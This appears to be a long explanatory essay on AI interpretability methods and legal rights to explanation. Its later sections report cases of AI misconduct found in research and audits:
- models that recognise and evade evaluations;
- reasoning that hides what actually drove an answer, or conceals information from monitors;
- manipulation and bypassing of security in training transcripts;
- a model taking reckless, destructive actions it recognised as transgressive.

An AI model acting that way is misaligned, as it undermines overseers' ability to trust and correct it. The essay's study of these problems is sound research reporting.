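- It is linear, meaning that if the model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the value it would get if the model contained that effect alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these two properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from the baseline to the case. The theorem also requires that the input can vary continuously around its present value, and that the baseline includes some cases outside the range of changes the user asks about. Finally, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple functions made of straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

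Suppose a user wants to know whether a model reacts to small changes in income. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering yes when it does, and specificity is the chance of correctly answering no when it does not, each for the model on which the user's rule does worst. Under the stated conditions, any rule that relies only on the attribution values satisfies

`specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity`

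Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so it already does as well as the limit allows.

If a model scores applicants on income alone, completeness requires the value for income to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If these are 60 and 40, the value is +20. If an engineer then raises the scores only of people with very high incomes, so that the average becomes 80, the value falls to −20, although the model scores the applicant and everyone with a similar income exactly as before. Similar changes to distant cases can also give the same value to two models that respond to a raise in opposite directions.

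The theorem concerns the worst case, and ordinary training might never produce such awkward models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on networks trained on five standard data tables and three collections of pictures. They checked whether each method could tell if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the output reacted to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case did much better on some of the tables, but were also close to guessing on pictures. The networks were small, but nobody had designed them to defeat the methods.

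Some methods still work despite the theorem. All the usual methods are correct for linear models, and the gradient, the model's rate of change at a point, is reliable for small enough changes. Users can also run the model again with different inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten inputs together, about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, more than 90 per cent of cases in which a 5 per cent change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1 per cent. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the inputs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a rejected applicant who asks only about income needs a few runs.

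Giving one value to a whole group of inputs may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that values for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that group values can succeed. In the lending example, the job and the payment record would share one value of 30, which is accurate but does not show which of them the lender used.

### The case for models that are readable from the start

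Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it, so an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it misleads one person in ten. This argument applies to explanations meant to reproduce the whole model, but a narrower explanation can be exactly right. For example, a lender can confirm that $1,000 less debt would have led to approval by running the model again with that change.

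Her main example is a rival to COMPAS made by CORELS, an algorithm that learns short lists of rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. CORELS finds such lists by minimising

`share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules`

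Here λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules had about the same rates of true and false alarms as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype one item in 100, and their errors are independent, about 73 per cent of 130-item forms contain at least one error.

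We learn little about machine learning from a readable model that matches COMPAS, because COMPAS is not a learned model. Rudin also reports that standard learning methods predict rearrest about as well as readable ones, which is better evidence, though it may only mean that nobody can predict rearrest well from such data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms her team compared on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more from reading its models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions.

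### How well readable models do on tables

Many recent comparisons use additive models, which have the form

`f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …`

Each part depends on only one or two inputs, so a person can view it as a curve or a coloured grid and add up the parts for any case. The best-known model of this kind is the Explainable Boosting Machine, developed at Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of XGBoost and random forests, two leading opaque methods that combine many decision trees. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real tables. The Explainable Boosting Machine and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting numbers. Methods designed to produce very short models took much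 longer to train.

Readable models sometimes perform worse than opaque ones. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be readable, which equalled every opaque model in the comparison on two datasets and was slightly behind XGBoost on three. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs. In favour of simple models, *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that they often reach more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones, though the remaining few per cent could matter in a hospital.

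A readable model can also be misleading about the world. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different algorithms can produce additive models that are equally accurate but contradict each other. If one model shows risk rising with age and another shows it falling, each accurately describes its own calculation, but at most one can be right about patients. Chang, Tan and colleagues also found that models using only a few inputs can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) considers how to choose, from several equally accurate models, the one that best suits a particular user.

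On balance, the evidence supports Rudin's claim for many tables. Opacity is often a choice there, so an organisation that uses an opaque model should at least have tried a readable one. People in some fields may also prefer to check a decision against earlier cases. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that this suits medicine and law, where practitioners already reason by comparison.

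### Pictures and language

A rule such as "if pixel 40,112 is brighter than 0.6" is readable but uninformative, because the brightness of one pixel does not mean anything to people the way a column in a table does. Image and language models have to build meaningful features from such raw inputs in their inner layers, where superposition can occur. Rudin concedes that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that readability is much harder to define there, but she holds that some forms of it need not reduce accuracy.

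Concept bottleneck models first score a picture on concepts that people understand, such as a hooked beak or a red breast, and then predict the bird's species from those scores alone. A person can inspect the scores and correct them. But *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that expert labels for the concepts are costly and hard to scale. It proposes using an existing AI model to describe each picture in words and a separate classifier that works from the descriptions. In both designs people can read the last step, but an opaque network still produces the scores or descriptions it relies on.

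In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the inner steps of small language models easier to read by forcing most of the weights to zero. They trained the models on computer code, and in the sparsest ones only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar average loss. The circuit that chooses between single and double quotation marks at the end of a piece of text has only 12 components and nine connections.

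In another circuit, the model computed how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and cause errors, and it did, even in ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that correctly predicts behavior on new inputs has much stronger support than one that only gives a plausible account of behavior already seen.

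However, the method takes a lot of labour and computation. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's work on each of the three circuits they examined by hand. They say their models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They had not managed to exceed tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models readable. At a given size, models with fewer non-zero weights were easier to read but less capable. Making the models larger without adding non-zero weights improved both readability and capability.

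*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to scale up the concept approach with Steerling, a language model whose predictions pass through more than 100,000 concepts, far more than earlier designs used. Steerling's developers want to reach millions of concepts.

No theorem shows that an accurate language model must be unreadable, though none of this work proves that one can be readable. Features must overlap only if they outnumber the dimensions, and the theorem on attributions does not apply to someone who can read the model or run it again. Elhage and colleagues found that superposition appeared and disappeared abruptly in their small networks, which gave them hope that engineers could eliminate it, though nobody yet knows how much this would reduce performance. Today's language models therefore seem to be hard to read because of the methods used to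 build them. Training rewards accuracy but not readability, and models trained under other constraints are easier to follow. It is unclear whether larger size alone would help, because Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition shrinks or grows as networks get larger.

Even if every part of a model had a clear label, people could take in only a limited amount. Rudin cites research suggesting that a person can hold only about seven items in mind at once. A user can check every concept behind an answer that depends on five of a model's 100,000 concepts, but if the answer depends slightly on 5,000 of them, even a complete and accurate list would not give the user a reason they could follow.

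## What can interpretability research show today?

Nobody can take in 100,000 concepts at once, but researchers can ask which of them led a model to a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability researchers investigate this by studying the model's inner workings, whereas most post-hoc explanations only relate outputs to inputs. They first have to separate the model's features, because superposition spreads them across many neurons.

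### Splitting a layer's activity into features

As a language model processes a word, each neuron in a layer takes on a value, and researchers call the full list of values an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that translates activations into features. It has a dictionary of directions, many more than the layer has neurons, and rebuilds each activation by adding together a few of them at various strengths. For example, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters.

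Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

`‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of entries in use)`

averaged over many activations. Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The reconstruction term, on the left, adds up the squared differences between them. The sparsity term charges a price λ for every entry the autoencoder uses.

The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows why training needs both terms. French was (1, 0), dogs (−0.5, 0.87) and tax (−0.5, −0.87), so a French text about dogs produces the activation (0.5, 0.87). French and dogs at strength 1 rebuild it exactly. French and dogs at strength 2 plus tax at strength 1 also rebuild it exactly, because the three directions sum to zero. The reconstruction term is therefore equally good for both solutions. The sparsity term favours the correct one because it uses two entries instead of three.

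The sparsity term can also make training learn the wrong entries. A fourth entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87) would rebuild the activation on its own, with half the sparsity penalty. If French texts about dogs are common, training may create one entry for the combination, although the network stores two separate features. Smith and colleagues list distortions of this general kind among the method's known problems.

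To label a dictionary entry, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't check the whole dictionary against them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data with known features instead. Three of the four leading designs it tested reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct activations well even when most of its entries are wrong.

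### Tracing one answer

Even a perfect dictionary would only describe what a model represents at one point in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that many behaviours come from several components interacting across layers, which is why researchers also study circuits.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the original's neurons. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature pushed later features and the final answer up or down. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and these influences as arrows. They removed the weak points and arrows and grouped related features by hand.

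In one example, the model answered "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. A more direct path also ran from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

But the graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. The researchers therefore tested the graph by changing features inside the original model and observing the output. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, it answered "Sacramento". They had fixed their feature labels and groups before running these tests, so the results could not influence how they described the features.

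### How a model comes to decline a question

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study hallucination. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the start of a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, with no sign that it was in a conversation, and the model continued with "Pickleball". Batkin is not a known athlete, and the model had only guessed a plausible sport. When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

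The attribution graph for the apology showed two competing groups of features. Those related to sport pushed the model to name a sport, while a stronger group, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", pushed it to apologise. Features that respond to almost any chat activate the "can't answer" group directly, so declining seems to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names make it more likely to decline.

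When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". The name activated features specific to Jordan, which activated others that the researchers labelled "known entity" and "known answer". These suppressed the "can't answer" group, which allowed the model to answer.

If this account is right, activating the "known answer" features should make the model invent a sport for Batkin. It did, and the sports it named included chess. Suppressing the same features in the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model answer with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "basketball".

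The mechanism also explained one of the model's mistakes. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too.

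The model recognised the name but lacked information about the papers, and the signal that switches off its default of abstaining was responding to the name. This kind of hallucination is an error in an existing mechanism for abstaining, which is more hopeful than finding no such mechanism. Training that ties the signal to specific knowledge might reduce such errors, though the study did not test this.

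Some of the tests did not go as the researchers expected. Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt did not make the model decline. They also had to push features far beyond their usual strength to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even their graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method copies the model's attention, the process that moves information between words, without explaining it. It also has trouble showing why something did not happen. When a jailbreak got the model to begin explaining how to make a bomb, the graph did not show why the refusal features had stayed inactive.

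### When a simpler tool does better

Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders would help with a practical task, detecting users who want help to cause harm. They compared them with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on a model's activations for labelled examples. They trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, including some with jailbreaks absent from the training set.

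Features were expected to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to learn a shortcut than a linear probe, which can use the whole activation. But the probe had an AUC of 0.999 on those prompts. A detector using the best single feature could not fit the training data. Detectors using about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

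The autoencoders also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on their rebuilt activations instead of the model's own scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts with the original autoencoders and 0.039 lower with the improved ones.

The features did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the original training data. All the harmful prompts were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions, and a feature that responded to question marks revealed the difference. The researchers removed this shortcut before training the probes, so the autoencoders contributed to the probes' success. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that simple methods found such flaws about as well.

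Smith and colleagues made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this and similar results, though they didn't call the method useless. They warned that one failed task proves little about others, but they worried more broadly that researchers had found few tasks where the method beat a good alternative.

### When several explanations fit

An intervention can show that a group of features affects an answer, but not that it is the only group that could. Suppose a network contains two groups of neurons, and each can produce the right answer alone. A researcher who keeps only one group finds that the network still answers correctly, and may conclude that this group explains the answer. Another researcher could keep only the other group and conclude the same about that one. Someone who deletes just one group finds that the answer doesn't change, and may conclude that the deleted group does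 not matter.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested how often more than one explanation fits the same network, using networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Researchers could not choose between them using the usual criteria for a good explanation.

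*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for the same problem in language models from three families by testing every subset of each group of neurons that a typical study would report. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Setting neurons to zero also led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with values from other inputs.

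The interventions in the finding about familiar names are good evidence that the "known answer" features influence whether Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer, since changing those features changed the output in the predicted direction. They are much weaker evidence that no other mechanism has the same effect. This limitation matters little for influencing a model, but a lot for certifying that it has no harmful mechanism.

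### Judging methods by their usefulness

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up the complete reverse-engineering of AI models as its main goal. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, proposes choosing a practical task, starting with the simplest method and moving to complicated ones only if that fails. Neel Nanda, a founding figure in the field who works at the company, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead.

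The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests before release, the model never behaved badly, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers then used steering: they compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases. This method worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, although the researchers had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model.

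Other researchers still hope to read whole networks. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American AI company, argued that most neurons have one main meaning after all. One neuron in an image network had seemed to respond to two unrelated things, cats' faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata reinterpreted it as a detector of pointed shapes. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata's team examined each neuron's positive and negative values separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of these had one main role and another 7 per cent had two related roles.

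Cammarata has also revisited GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret 1.7 per cent of the model's 307,200 neurons in 2023 and now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in his blog post *I Can See Everything* against reading this work as a like-for-like jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent. Nanda objects that knowing a neuron's main meaning does not reveal everything it does in combination with others. If Cammarata is right, superposition is a smaller obstacle than most researchers had thought, but researchers would still have to work out how the neurons produce an answer.

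### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is much easier to examine than a model's internal computation, but it can be a plausible argument for an answer that the model reached in another way. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem whose last step was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model could not calculate the cosine, but the prompt mentioned that a user had worked out the final answer as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated it. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5.

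In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured how often models fail to mention this kind of influence. Young gave 12 reasoning models with public parameters 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints pointing to a particular answer, such as a user's opinion or a remark in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. In a similar test, Chen and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

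Young found that the training method and the model's family predicted these differences better than size did, so developers can probably influence them. The rates depend on how one defines acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases where it had changed the answer:

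| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The final answer did not mention the hint in about two-thirds of these cases, and neither the answer nor the reasoning mentioned it in about an eighth. But the study identified mentions by counting keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.

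Written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If the text contains a plan to cheat, an overseer has good reason to investigate, but text that shows no problem may omit what mattered. Researchers can test whether the reasoning affects the answer by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on that part of the text. Young cites work by Lanham and colleagues in which the effect varied widely between tasks.

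Training can worsen the omissions in a model's written reasoning. Chen and colleagues used rewards that made models exploit hints more often, and the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Researchers have also shown that models can hide information in reasoning that looks harmless, so a monitor that reads the text may find nothing wrong.

### Interpretability in audits before release

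Developers have begun to use interpretability to look for what a model's written reasoning omits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. One copy of a model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both copies for matching the original as closely as possible, and the finished systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

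This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers started both copies on summaries of text so that the descriptions would begin as normal prose. They also checked for a hidden code by rewording descriptions and translating them into French. The second copy could still rebuild the activations almost as well from these versions, so it was probably using the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

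The method's best-documented success came during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, before its release in February 2026. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied, and before any obvious clue in the prompt, such as the word "vodka". The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. They searched the data and found such examples, which supported the explanation independently of the descriptions.

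The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model has read. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a Korean chronicle that the text did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were also more reliable. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have nothing to check a description of the model's intentions against, and it may be wrong just as often.

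The team therefore tested whether the descriptions changed when they should. They looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a scenario as a test, and found them in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model had never written that it thought it was being tested. The signs became more frequent when the researchers steered the model towards recognising tests, and generally less frequent when they made the prompts more realistic. They use the figures to compare evaluations, not to estimate the probability that the model has recognised a test.

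In another trial, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Agents with natural language autoencoders could identify the cause of its behaviour without seeing its training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, the part of the audit that looks for harmful aims and behaviour, according to the model's system card. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a system that flagged training transcripts in which certain features were unusually active, which turned up episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security.

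These findings appear to have informed Anthropic's decisions without settling any of them. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model recognised these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Anthropic still released the model, with extra safeguards in the Fable version. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later system card, thezvi complains that Anthropic still decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold by overall impression.

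Interpretability is meant to help assess the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. In September 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low". It cited a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests, not anything researchers had found inside its models.

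## Does a person affected by an AI decision need an explanation?

Anthropic's researchers can examine a model's internals to look for the cause of its behaviour. People whom a bank turns down or a judge sends to prison usually see a score at most, and courts have had to decide whether they are entitled to more. The best-known early disputes were about formulas that companies kept secret, rather than neural networks that nobody could interpret.

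### Two American disputes over secret scores

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the program that predicts rearrest. The scores put Loomis at high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six in prison and the rest under supervision.

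Loomis appealed on due process grounds, citing the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis could not check the scores because the developer, Northpointe, treats the weights behind them as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal without dissent. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as the number of earlier arrests, that he had the same report as the judge, and that he could use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong.

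A defendant can correct the inputs this way, but cannot question what the program did with them. Because how the program worked was secret, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis argued that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state argued that it only compared men with other men. The court accepted the use of gender without settling this dispute, because it thought a program that ignored gender would misjudge both sexes.

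The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Each report must carry a written warning that the weights are secret, that the scores identify groups and not individuals, that some studies suggest the program rates minority offenders too high, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. A judge who reads this learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the ruling in place.

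Houston's school district gave its secret score much more weight. From 2011, software from the company SAS compared the progress of each teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and teachers who scored below −2 fell into the lowest of five categories. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

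The teachers' union and nine teachers sued, and federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith ruled on the main arguments in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (S.D. Tex. 2017). Smith found that teachers could not meaningfully check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly. The district did not have the formula and did not audit the results. The teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than a teacher would, could not reproduce the scores. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake it knew about. Changing one teacher's data meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

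Smith drew on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested, which an appeals court held was unfair. Smith reasoned that teachers likewise had to be able to check their scores. He wrote that if a public employer cannot reconcile a secret score with a fair procedure, it should drop the policy and leave the trade secret intact. He did not order SAS to publish anything.

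The teachers lost their other claims, including that the scores were too poor a measure to be a rational basis for judging them. Smith held that the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The argument that succeeded was about checking the calculation, and the ruling was not final and only allowed that claim to go ahead. The district settled in October 2017, as Education Week (2017) reported. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national body, says the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

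The courts differed mainly over how much the score had mattered. The judge who sentenced Loomis said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, while Houston had set targets for removing teachers with low scores. Publishing the formula would have removed most of the obstacle to checking the scores in both cases. The Houston teachers would also have needed the test results of other teachers' pupils, since each score depended on all the others. This raises a privacy problem that a simpler formula would not solve.

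### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. These exceptions come with safeguards, such as the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. People subject to such decisions can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

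In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) decided who has to provide that information. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had passed on negative information about a woman to a lender, which refused her a loan. When she asked how the agency had scored her, it gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the contract decisions.

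The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, borrowers would have nobody to ask about the score, because the agency could reply that it had decided nothing and the bank generally would not know how the agency had reached the score. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the first time the Court had interpreted Article 22.

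In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too weak. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet explained that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

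An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice instead held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that requirement, and the duty applies even if the company's system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

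Under the Court's ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In Houston, the judge's remedy was to protect the secret and stop the use of the score. The European rule lets the company keep using its score but allows an official to examine how it works. The decision binds courts throughout the EU, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

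The words "actually applied" could cause trouble for companies that use opaque models. If a lender explains a neural network's output with a post-hoc method, the explanation may not match what the network did.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which people take part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it may not know how the system works. In SCHUFA, the Court observed that a bank generally does not know how a credit agency calculates its scores.

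It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, according to its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in areas such as employment, law enforcement and access to essential services.

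Article 86 is not among the exceptions listed in the amended *Article 113*, so formally it already applies. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules take effect, and a borrower could reply that Article 86 refers to a list of uses that is already part of the Act. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the firmer basis for a claim.

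### Why people might be owed reasons

The Court of Justice justified the right to an explanation on the grounds that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand what led to it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a broader argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). People depend on institutions such as employers, banks and welfare offices, whose rules they did not choose. They need to know what those rules are and how officials applied them in order to look after their own interests, an ability Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy".

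Someone who knows that a bank counted a missed payment against them can show that the bank has the wrong person, and someone who knows that debt mattered can pay some of it off before applying again. Reasons also help people hold someone responsible, because a journalist, a regulator or an appeal court can test a stated reason. If the only reason is that the computer produced a 3, each person involved can blame another, as SCHUFA did when it pointed to its clients.

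Rudin argues for readable models because hidden mistakes are dangerous in high-stakes decisions, which supports part of this argument. But she does not want organisations to give reasons by attaching explanations to opaque models, because an inaccurate explanation could lead a person to contest the wrong thing. In her view, an organisation that owes people reasons should use a model it can read.

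### Tested drugs, audits and opaque people

Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argues against putting explanation before accuracy in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good grounds because they had seen the results. Doctors have also adopted treatments that had a convincing theory behind them but turned out not to work. London concludes that it is more important to test whether a system is accurate for a particular task than to explain how it works.

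The Epic sepsis model supports London's point, since the researchers in Michigan found that it performed poorly without examining how it made its predictions. But knowing that it used antibiotics as an input helps explain why it did badly.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan objects that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or detecting discrimination, and often have better ways to achieve them. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients to whom the American health-care program had given the same score, and found that it favoured White patients. An explanation of any one patient's score would probably not have revealed this. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* similarly warns against treating transparency as a cure for every ethical problem, and recommends audits.

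However, an audit can only find mistakes if someone carries it out. Houston's school district never checked the scores it bought, and the teachers could not check them. An individual explanation gives the person with the strongest motive to find a mistake a chance to do so, even if nobody in authority is looking.

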